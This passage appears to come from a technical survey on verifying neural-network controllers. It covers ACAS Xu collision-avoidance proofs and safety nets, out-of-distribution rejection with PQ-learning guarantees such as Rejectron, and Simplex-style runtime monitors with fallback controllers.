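Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, settled the question using backward reachability. This method starts with all the situations that count as a collision and traces back how the aircraft could have got there.

They first add a step that rounds the positions, speeds and heading before the network receives them, much as Jia and Rinard did for single outputs. Then they take a small set of collision states and a last command, such as a strong right turn, and compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. For a fixed command this calculation is exact. Next they run the network on every rounded state from one second earlier and discard those where it would have given a different command. They repeat these steps with the states that remain.

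If every such trail runs out of earlier states, the system with rounding is safe. But if a trail leads back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it describes a complete encounter that ends in a collision. Bak and Tran replay that encounter on the original networks, without rounding, and if the aircraft miss each other, halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this eventually gives either a safety proof for the system with rounding or a real collision for the original one.

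The analysis favours the system by assuming that sensors are perfect, the aircraft responds instantly, both aircraft fly at constant speed and the intruder flies in a straight line. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Real conditions are harder, so the system should at least be safe under these assumptions.

Bak and Tran divided the collision states into 1,267,200 cells by position (4 parts), speed of the aircraft with the system (11), speed of the intruder (12), heading (240), previous command (5), and whether the aircraft stay at the same height (2). The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks produced the same collision.

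In one of these encounters, the intruder comes from behind at 1,100 feet per second, close to the speed of sound, while the other aircraft flies at 114 feet per second. The slower aircraft is already moving out of the way, and given their starting positions and speeds, the two would pass about 4,300 feet apart if both flew straight. The network instead advises a weak right turn, which takes the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path, and 54 seconds later they are 254 feet apart.

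Such a fast intruder is unusual, but another collision happened at 390 and 111 feet per second (about 266 and 76 miles per hour), which are ordinary speeds for a small aeroplane and a drone. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those are the same direction, but as inputs to the network they are as far apart as two angles can be. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. Giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle, which don't jump, might fix the problem.

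They did prove that the version with rounding is safe over a narrower range, in which the aircraft with the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder flies at any speed in the design range. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. The result is of limited use for drones, since 1,000 feet per second is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the search found a collision under the original networks at 964.

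### What random simulation missed

The developers originally tested the networks on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran the same number under their own assumptions, choosing starting situations evenly from the whole operating range, and repeated this a hundred times for each of the two height conditions.

| | Aircraft stay at the same height | Height difference shrinking |
|---|---|---|
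| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest aircraft with the system, in 150 million simulations | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

With an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, about 93% of batches would contain none, so a developer who ran only one batch would most likely have concluded that this case was safe. Even 150 million simulations at the same height produced no collision with an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, so they missed the one at 390 feet per second.

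The averages also depend on how often each kind of encounter occurs. Real traffic isn't spread evenly over all speeds and directions, so 17 in 1.5 million is not an estimate of the risk in service. And a system can reduce the total number of collisions while causing some that wouldn't have happened without it, like the one with the intruder from behind.

### Keeping part of the table

One repair is to keep the table wherever the networks can't be proven to agree with it. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the input space into boxes with grid points at the corners. For each box, verification tools try to prove that the network can give only advisories that the table gives at some corner. If the proof fails, the aircraft keeps that part of the table as a "safety net". In flight, a simple check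 of the current box determines whether the system uses the network or the stored entries.

The networks can therefore be wrong in places without affecting the result, and if the verifier runs out of time, the only effect is that the system needs more memory. The guarantee covers whole boxes, including the space between grid points. But Damour and colleagues worked out the guarantee only for aircraft at the same height with speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes.

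Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, released the first open version of a safety net for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran each network on every grid point, instead of using a verifier, and stored the table's answer wherever the network differed. The networks matched the table on 99.65% of points for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS. In flight, the system rounds its situation to the nearest grid point, so its advice always matches the table's advice there.

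The hybrids take up about 5 MB and 234 MB. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with 4 GB for the full ACAS X table, but the imitations are much smaller systems. The imitations' own score tables take up 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, so the hybrids are closer to eight and five times smaller. Since these networks only have to pick the best advisory, a table could store just that advisory for each grid point. At one byte per point, the two tables would take up about 2 MB and 36 MB, less than the hybrids. More compact storage would shrink the VerticalCAS hybrid to an estimated 20 MB or so. The hybrid approach may also be more useful for the full ACAS Xu, where Christensen and colleagues estimate over a billion grid points for each network.

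Rounding to the nearest grid point also departs from the original system, which blends the scores of neighbouring points. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) that blending can produce advice that none of the neighbours gives. Suppose advisories A, B and C score 10, 0 and 6 at one grid point and 0, 10 and 6 at the next, and the system gives the advisory with the highest score. It gives A at the first point and B at the second, but halfway between them the blended scores are 5, 5 and 6, so it gives C. Checking the table at its grid points therefore doesn't fully show what the original system advises between them.

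### Unsafe advice in the table itself

A safety net guarantees agreement with the table, even where the table's advice is unsafe. Jeannin and colleagues had examined a table from ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, while it was still in development. They derived formulas for the situations in which each advisory is safe, proved them with a theorem prover, and compared them with the table at all 648.6 billion grid points. At about 2.3% of the points, the table's advice was not provably safe although a safer advisory was available. That figure assumes the pilot reacts after three seconds; with an immediate reaction, it was 2.4%.

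In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute. An intruder 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate. If both carry on, they will be about 1,000 feet apart in height when they pass. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The aircraft levels off, and the intruder descends to within 67 feet of its height as they pass. Jeannin and colleagues traced this to a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft pass, which the developers then began improving.

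The 2.3% probably overstates the danger. The formulas assume that the pilot follows one advisory forever, but the real system can correct its advice a second later, and would in many of these cases. The comparison also leaves out adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. Still, a network that copied this table perfectly would have included its mistakes.

### Proofs without a time limit

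The formulas can also be used to check a network directly, without the table. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) does this with a logic for systems in which a computer makes decisions at intervals while physical quantities change continuously.

Suppose a car is closing at 10 metres per second on another that drives at a steady speed. The first car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and decides once a second whether to brake or coast. Braking to match the speed of the car ahead uses up 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres of the gap. Coasting for one second uses up another 10, so coasting is safe only if the gap is more than 20 metres. At 15 metres, the car has to brake. A controller that always follows this rule ends every second with enough room to brake, so it is safe in the next second too, and so on indefinitely.

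Engineers can prove such a rule once, for the physical system alone. A verifier then only has to show that the network's output obeys the rule in every situation where a safe choice still exists. Like "turn if the intruder is dead ahead", this is a property of single outputs, but it also guarantees closed-loop safety. The rules contain products and squares, which ordinary verifiers can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool that approximates them with straight lines and checks any apparent violation exactly.

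The verification covered eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict", with intruders in level flight. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one case, the system issued a climb advisory and then reversed it, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The two networks that were safe against intruders in level flight failed when the intruder was allowed to climb or descend.

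These results don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS, because the networks are different and the earlier proof covers only situations that can arise when the system has handled the encounter from the start. Teuber and colleagues require safe advice in every situation where safe advice still exists under their rule, however the situation arose. Their proofs also leave out "clear of conflict" advice, so they don't show that the system always warns the pilot in time.

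For each unsafe network, the tool lists every region where the advice breaks the rule. These lists contain between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. Engineers can use them to retrain the network or to decide where another controller should take over. Clavière and colleagues suggest a similar use for the 9.7% of starting situations that they could not prove safe.

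## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs with a guarantee

The ACAS Xu networks have a handful of inputs with physical meanings, so engineers can list the regions where another controller should take over. Nobody can write such a list for a photograph classifier, so the system has to check each input as it arrives and reject it if the model's answer can't be trusted. Most systems do this with a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs that the training distribution P would produce rarely or never. These detectors usually have no proven guarantees. A line of theory that began in 2020 proves limits on both errors and needless rejections, but it relies on assumptions that many applications can't meet.

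### Three scores and how they fail

A detector gives each input a score and rejects the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar data, for example so that the detector accepts 95% of it. Three scores are common.

| Score | Formula | Rejects when the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Largest p(k given x) over the classes k | Low |
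| Feature distance | Smallest (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c) over the classes c | High |
| Likelihood | log p(x) | Low |

p(k given x) is the classifier's confidence in class k, and e(x) is the vector of features the network computes just before its final layer. μ_c is the average of those features for class c, and Σ is their covariance matrix. The density p(x) comes from a separate model of the training inputs.

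Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these scores measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Low confidence means the classifier can't choose between the classes it knows. This happens with familiar photographs that show two objects, whereas a classifier of cats and dogs may be confident about an aeroplane that shares a few features with cats but not with dogs. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, 14 image classifiers using confidence and similar scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. A language model that classifies how two sentences relate accepted over 92% of pairs of questions and possible answers, which came from a dataset for a different task.

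Feature distance fails when the network never learned the features that matter, as in Yu and colleagues' tests on materials. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance score ranked a random dog image as less familiar than a random image of an aeroplane, cat or truck only 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

A likelihood score can get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its model of the familiar data gets better. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Given one random input of each kind, the exactly correct model of the familiar inputs assigns the familiar one a higher likelihood 85.5% of the time. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below zero does so 92.1% of the time, because its score falls as the input increases, which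 gives the best possible ranking in this example.

The usual remedies are of limited help. Training the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images lowered its accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar objects. Larger networks learn more features, but even the largest that Li and colleagues tested could not distinguish some unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Detection also has theoretical limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in one setting, detection is learnable only if the available models include every possible classifier, except perhaps the one that classifies every input as unfamiliar. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic" because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They turn several negative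 results into positive ones by letting the number of examples needed vary from case to case, instead of requiring one number that is always enough. A detector may therefore be worth having, but an engineer can't infer from its performance on one kind of unfamiliar input that it will catch another.

### Why the learner needs to see the test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, ask instead whether the training data determine an input's label. In their theory, the learner receives n labelled examples from P, the training distribution, and n unlabelled inputs from Q, the distribution in use. A fixed rule f gives every input's true label, yes or no, under both distributions. The learner isn't given f, but is given a class of rules, C, that contains it. It produces a selective classifier, which labels some inputs and rejects the rest.

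No guarantee is possible without rejection. If P produces the same input every time, the learner sees only one label, and a classifier that must label every input may be wrong on everything from Q.

The guarantee also requires unlabelled test inputs, because even a classifier with an error rate of 0.1% on P makes some mistakes, and Q may contain only inputs that it gets wrong. For example, a spammer who finds one forbidden image that a filter lets through can send thousands of near-copies of it. The filter can't reject every image it might be wrong about, because that could be nearly all of them. But the near-copies stand out in a batch, even without labels.

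An algorithm PQ-learns the class C if, for every P, every Q and every f in C, its selective classifier satisfies

(share of P rejected) + (share of Q accepted and mislabelled) ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially as ε and δ shrink.

The first term is the false rejection rate. It is measured on P because nobody can guarantee few rejections on Q, where every input may have an unknowable label. The second term counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs from Q, including those the system rejects. If ε is 1% and the system rejects 98% of Q, half of its answers could be wrong.

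### Rejectron, step by step

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search C for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training example but differs from it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If c differs from h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input where the two differ, and return to step 2.
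4. Otherwise stop, and use h's label for every input that no round has rejected.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Step 2 needs only a training procedure that finds the rule in C with the fewest errors. The engineer gives it an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled as h labels them, and one copy of each accepted test input, with the opposite label to the one h gives it. A mistake on one training example then adds more errors than mistakes on all the test inputs combined.

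Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of intervals on a line, where the label is yes between two unknown points and no everywhere else. Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, with yes at 4, 5 and 6. The interval must start between 3 and 4 and end between 6 and 7, so a system that rejects inputs in those two gaps can avoid all errors. It can still answer no at 1,000, because no interval that contains 6 but not 7 can contain 1,000. A distance-based envelope would reject that input.

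Now suppose all ten training labels are no. The classifier h labels every input no, but there could be a short yes-interval in any gap between training inputs, or beyond either end. Rejecting every input where it might be would leave only the ten training inputs. Rejectron can reject fewer inputs by using the test inputs. Suppose there are 100 of them, with 40 between 7 and 8 and six in each of the other ten gaps (counting the two ends), and ε is 10%. In the first round, c labels only the stretch containing the 40 yes. It differs from h on 40% of the test inputs, so Rejectron rejects that stretch. In the second round, no interval that fits the training labels contains more than six accepted test inputs. This is 6% of the test inputs, which is below ε, so Rejectron stops, with at most six errors in the whole batch.

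The true rule f agrees with all the training labels, so it is one of the classifiers that step 2 could have chosen. When Rejectron stops, no such classifier differs from h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so h is wrong on at most that fraction. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so with enough training examples it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from P.

How many are enough depends on the VC dimension of C, written d here. It is the largest number of inputs to which the rules in C can give every combination of labels. Intervals have d = 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points, but it can't include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of P and mislabels at most 2ε* of Q, where

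ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For intervals and δ = 1%, the guarantee limits rejections to 13% and errors to 26% with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs. With a million of each, the limits are 1.5% and 3.1%.

Ignoring the logarithm, both limits shrink in proportion to √(d/n). When P and Q are the same, the error of ordinary learning shrinks much faster, roughly as d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable. For every d, there is a class of rules and a pair of distributions for which no algorithm can get the sum of rejections and errors below a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q.

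### What happens when P and Q barely overlap

Goldwasser and colleagues also bound the rejections that users will actually see:

(share of Q rejected) ≤ (share of P rejected) + (total variation distance between P and Q).

The total variation distance between P and Q is half the sum, over all inputs, of the absolute difference between an input's probability under P and under Q. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. Suppose nine tenths of Q has the same distribution as P and the remaining tenth consists of inputs that never occur under P. The distance is then 0.1, and a system that rejects 1% of inputs from P rejects at most 11% of inputs from Q.

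If P and Q don't overlap at all, the bound is at least 100%, so it gives no guarantee. A system that rejects every input from Q then makes no errors and meets the definition of PQ learning. Rejecting everything may also be the only safe choice if the rules in C don't determine any of those labels. The theory therefore guarantees few wrong answers in an uncovered region, but not that the system will answer at all. Whether it does depends on C, as it did at 1,000 in the interval example.

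A second bound covers the case where P and Q partly overlap. If 1% of inputs from P are rejected, then rejected inputs that are no more than five times as common under Q as under P make up at most 5% of Q.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get a faster rate by putting a price on rejection. An error costs 1 and a rejection costs α. Their algorithm looks at all the rules in C that fit the training labels and chooses rejections that keep the worst possible total cost as low as it can. The expected cost per test input is at most

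α × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

For intervals with 10,000 examples, α = 0.1 and a distance of 0.1, this comes to 0.016. This is consistent with the lower bound because the method doesn't separately limit rejections under P. The figure is an average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can give a higher value.

### Handwritten letters and neural networks

Goldwasser and colleagues tested URejectron, a relative of Rejectron, on images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. They trained classifiers on 7,000 images of each letter. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) got 3.6% of new images of these letters wrong, and a small neural network got 1.3% wrong. They tested URejectron on two sets of 48,000 images, and half of each set was new images of the same lower-case letters. The other half of the first set was capitals. For the other half of the second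 set, they made 3,000 copies of one misclassified image of each letter, each with one pixel changed too slightly to notice.

URejectron decides which inputs to reject without using the training labels. In the simplified version tested, a second classifier learned to tell training images from test images, and the system rejected any image that this classifier scored as too likely to be a test image. With a suitable threshold, it had low false rejection and error rates on both test sets. SelectiveNet, a network that learns what to reject from the training data alone, did well only on the test set with capitals.

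| Images | SelectiveNet's rejections | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters only | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half repeated mistakes | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The last error rate may cover only the repeated images, because the lower-case half would have kept the rate for the full set below 50%. In any case, a better network wouldn't solve the problem. If a system's rejection rule is set before the test inputs arrive, someone can raise its error rate by finding one input that it accepts and misclassifies, then repeating that input.

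Telling training inputs from test inputs isn't always enough. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example with four points on a circle, u, v and their opposites, −u and −v. Each rule in C draws a line through the centre and labels one side yes and the other no. The training data contain only u and −u, while the test inputs include all four points. The system should reject v and −v, since their labels are unknown. But every line through the centre puts u and −u on opposite sides, so no rule in C can separate the training pair from the other pair. The paper's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first divides the inputs by h's label. Each half then contains one point from each pair, and a line through the centre can separate them.

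Neural networks raise a further difficulty because d is usually enormous. If d is a million, getting ε* down to 10% takes about 20 billion labelled examples. This is because a very flexible network can, in step 2, match h on all the training examples and still contradict it on almost any test input, familiar or not, so Rejectron would reject far too much.

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) call this lack of control over overfitting the most significant obstacle to using Rejectron. They also point out that Rejectron handles only two classes and copies the training set too many times. With the 56,000 training letters, step 2 would need about three billion examples. Their version, the Detectron, gives each test input a small weight instead of copying the training data. It also trains a second group of networks to contradict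 h on fresh inputs from P, and raises an alarm only if contradicting h is easier on the test inputs than on the fresh ones. It outperformed earlier methods at detecting harmful shifts, particularly with as few as ten test inputs. But an alarm applies to the whole batch, and the absence of an alarm doesn't limit the error rate.

### Accepting or refusing a whole test set

Rejectron also needs a training procedure that finds the best rule in C, which is NP-hard for many simple classes. Kalai and Kanade showed that PQ learning can be done by solving an easier problem, in which the learner has to avoid only one kind of error, such as false alarms. Even this problem appears to have no efficient algorithm for rules as simple as "yes if conditions A, B and C all hold" when nothing is known about P.

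Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the task easier in another way, by having the learner accept or reject the entire test set at once. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have an error of at most ε on the test distribution Q. If Q is the same as the training distribution P, the learner must accept. Both conditions must hold with high probability. The guarantee also requires P to have a convenient form, such as a normal distribution, but assumes nothing about Q.

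Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of the inputs, such as x₁, x₁x₂ or x₁²x₃:

1. Compute every moment with up to k factors on the test set.
2. Refuse the test set if any of them is far from its value under P.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and use its sign as the label.

This works for classes whose rules fit between two polynomials, one never above the rule and the other never below it, with a small average squared gap under P. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so if the moments match, its average is also small under Q, and the classifier's error there can't be large.

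With 100 inputs, the number of moments grows from about 4.6 million for k = 4 to about 47 trillion for k = 10. For some classes, no method is fast. Klivans and colleagues proved that testable learning of convex regions takes time exponential in the number of inputs, although ordinary learning of them is considerably faster.

A few outliers can also change moments a lot. If x follows the standard normal distribution, the average of x⁴ is 3. Replacing one test input in 100,000 with the value 100 raises it to about 1,003, so the learner would reject the whole test set because 0.001% of it changed. The definition allows this, since it requires acceptance only when P and Q are identical. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, fixed the problem by removing outliers first. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose square is much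 larger on average over the test set than under P, and rejects the inputs where it is largest. For several standard classes, the same idea gave them the first PQ learners whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Researchers have since extended both approaches. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) presents testable learners that accept large families of shifted test distributions. They do the slow computation during training, so checking a test set is quick. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) reports the first efficient testable learners for neural networks. The fastest handles networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, if the training distribution meets certain conditions.

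*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) improved PQ learning for several classes of rules. For rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and not D) or ..." with s terms, the running time falls from roughly m to the power √s to roughly m to the power log² s, if every combination of the m yes-or-no inputs is equally likely in training. For rules that combine a fixed number of linear boundaries, the paper gives the first method that works for a wide range of bell-like training distributions, and its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs. These results describe how running time grows, so the algorithms may still be slow on real problems.

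Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, found that refusing whole test sets is no easier than rejecting single inputs if nothing is known about P. They turn any testable learner into a PQ learner by dividing the input space into regions. The PQ learner uses the testable learner's classifier in regions where the testable learner accepts, and rejects inputs in regions where nearly all the inputs come from the test set. In regions where nearly all come from the training set, it can assign any label, because inputs drawn from Q rarely fall there. Testable learning of even a single linear boundary is therefore probably intractable without an assumption about P. This obstacle disappears for linear boundaries if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before the test set arrives.

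### If the labelling rule is different

All of these results need a link between the labels under P and the labels under Q. Suppose the inputs stay the same but a change in the law reverses the correct label for a fifth of them. A testable learner has to accept, since P and Q are identical, and a PQ learner may reject very little. Both are wrong on about 20% of inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that more unlabelled data wouldn't help, because it describes the new inputs more precisely but doesn't rule out any labelling rule compatible with those inputs.

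The rule can also stay fixed but lie outside C. In the interval example, Rejectron answers no at 1,000 because a single interval can't reach it. If the true rule has a second yes-interval around 1,000, that answer is wrong, and neither the training labels nor the test inputs would reveal the error.

Theorists measure both problems with a quantity λ, the smallest sum of error rates on P and Q that any single rule in C achieves. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that no testable learner can guarantee an error much below λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that λ generally can't be estimated without labels from Q. An engineer therefore has to use knowledge of the problem to justify assuming that λ is small, much as they would to justify a Lipschitz constant.

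Small misfits also weaken guarantees more here than in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best rule in C has an error rate of η on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that errors on Q and rejections on P are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. Algorithms achieve weaker guarantees than this limit allows. The 2026 bound of Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues includes twice the misfit on the training data, divided by the permitted false rejection rate. If the same rule is best on both distributions, with an error of 1% on each, and the system may reject 10% of P, the guarantee allows errors on about 21% of Q.

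Stavropoulos has tightened the corresponding guarantee for testable learning. The earlier guarantee allowed three times the error of the best rule even when P and Q were the same, or 15% if the best rule's error is 5%. The new benchmark lowers this to twice the error, or 10%, and a learner can work towards it without labels from Q.

The guarantees are also averages, so a false rejection rate of 1% could mean that the system rejects everyone in a group that makes up 1% of P. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven rejections can harm people, and prefer collecting more varied training data where possible.

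### When inputs arrive one at a time

Rejectron needs a batch of test inputs, which suits a laboratory that classifies a week's scans together but not an aircraft system that must act on each input as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a late check can still be useful, as when a website reviews each day's images and takes some down afterwards. A late check doesn't help if the first wrong answer causes the harm.

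*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs that arrive one at a time. Some are drawn from P, and an adversary inserts any number of others without revealing which ones it inserted. The true rule still belongs to a known class with VC dimension d. Mistakes count against the learner on every input, but rejections count only on inputs drawn from P.

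If the learner knows P, the algorithm measures its uncertainty by how many rules still fit the labels seen so far, weighted by how varied their answers are on typical inputs. For each new input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the label were yes and if it were no. If a lot would remain either way, it rejects the input. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so every mistake removes a fixed share of what was left. Over T inputs, it makes at most d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes and rejects at most two ordinary inputs on average. For intervals and a million inputs, this is at most 96 mistakes, however many of the inputs the adversary chose.

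The guarantee is much weaker if P is unknown. When the adversary fixes all its inputs in advance, an algorithm can limit mistakes and needless rejections to about √(dT) each, or roughly 1,400 for intervals and a million inputs, ignoring constants. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can substantially improve on this balance between mistakes and rejections.

These algorithms also need to receive the true labels as they go, at least for the inputs they answer. Blanchard and colleagues' example is a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and gets the correct answer a moment later. A system that classifies lung scans may wait months for the correct answer. The limit of 96 mistakes also doesn't restrict when they happen, so they could all come on the first day.

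A controller's inputs also depend on its own earlier outputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to this case. Its learner imitates an expert's actions in an environment that may respond differently from the training environment. The learner certifies whole sequences of actions instead of single labels, and may stop partway through a sequence.

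## What the system does after it rejects an input

A photo-sorting program can leave a picture unlabelled after rejecting it, but a car travelling at 70 miles an hour must still be controlled after it rejects a camera image. Whatever takes over is called the fallback, which may be a simpler controller, a safe action or a person. Any guarantee after a rejection depends on the fallback working and taking over early enough.

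### Switching while recovery is still possible

The standard design for handling a rejected input is the Simplex architecture. An unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally steers the system. A monitor switches to a simpler, verified fallback controller before the system reaches a state from which the fallback could no longer recover.

A system can be within its safety limits and already be unable to stay within them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from that state onward.

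Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is 40 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, and between checks the network might accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. In a tenth of a second the car could cover 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second. The monitor therefore has to start braking if the gap is less than

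2 + 20.3²/(2 × 5) ≈ 43.2 metres.

If the gap is 50 metres, the network can take any action for the next tenth of a second. The calculation doesn't depend on the network or its training data, so the guarantee covers familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, and the monitor doesn't need to detect which are which.

The monitor needs a correct physical model of the car's braking. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car needs about 10 metres more to stop. On a wet road that halves the braking force, it needs about 84 metres, and a monitor that still uses 43.2 metres will let it hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The monitor also needs a correct measurement of the gap. If that measurement comes from the same camera network that steers the car, one strange image can make both the steering and the measurement wrong. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the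 monitor and fallback must run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can break the guarantee.

If the monitor handed control back to the model as soon as the gap was large enough, the car might alternate between braking and accelerating several times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) avoids this by keeping the fallback in control for a minimum time, so that the system settles before the switch.

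The fallback can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) relies on this in proposing Simplex for controllers built with large general-purpose models. For example, a robot that follows spoken instructions might have a fallback that only stops it. Working out which states are recoverable is usually the harder part, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this limits how good the switching rule can be.

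### Checking ahead during operation

Instead of computing all the recoverable states in advance, a monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use this to remove the need for a verified fallback. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A second controller, also unverified, builds a plan that starts with this command and should end somewhere the system can stay safely, such as parked at the roadside.
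3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the one in storage.
4. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

If the new plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the old plan, which the monitor has already checked. As long as the system starts with a safe plan and the monitor and its model of the system are correct, it always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision, but with the checked plans the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

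A monitor could also keep the system safe by rejecting every new plan, but that would make the main controller useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the main controller stays in charge throughout if three conditions hold: its commands always leave a way to recover, the second controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

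Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use a similar idea to check a safety certificate, a network that marks which states are safe. In their example, one satellite approaches another. A verifier took 253 seconds to check all states for a certificate with four layers of eight units. It had not finished after two hours when the certificate had eight layers of 16 units. Their monitor checks only the states the satellite could soon reach, given the limits of its thrusters.

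Suppose the monitor observes the satellite every ε seconds and the fail-safe needs h seconds to work. Each check must finish within ε seconds and cover the next 2ε + h seconds, so that the fail-safe can start in time. One ε allows for the check itself, and the other for the wait until the next check finishes. With ε = 0.1 and h = 5, each check must cover the next 5.2 seconds.

The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead, and the satellite's control interval was 100 milliseconds. But the proof requires every check to finish on time, and a low average doesn't guarantee that. Checks may also take longer near the edge of the safe region, where a late warning would do the most harm. With the eight-layer certificate, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Some of the additional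 warnings may be needless, since a longer lookahead includes more states that the satellite will never reach.

### Asking a mentor

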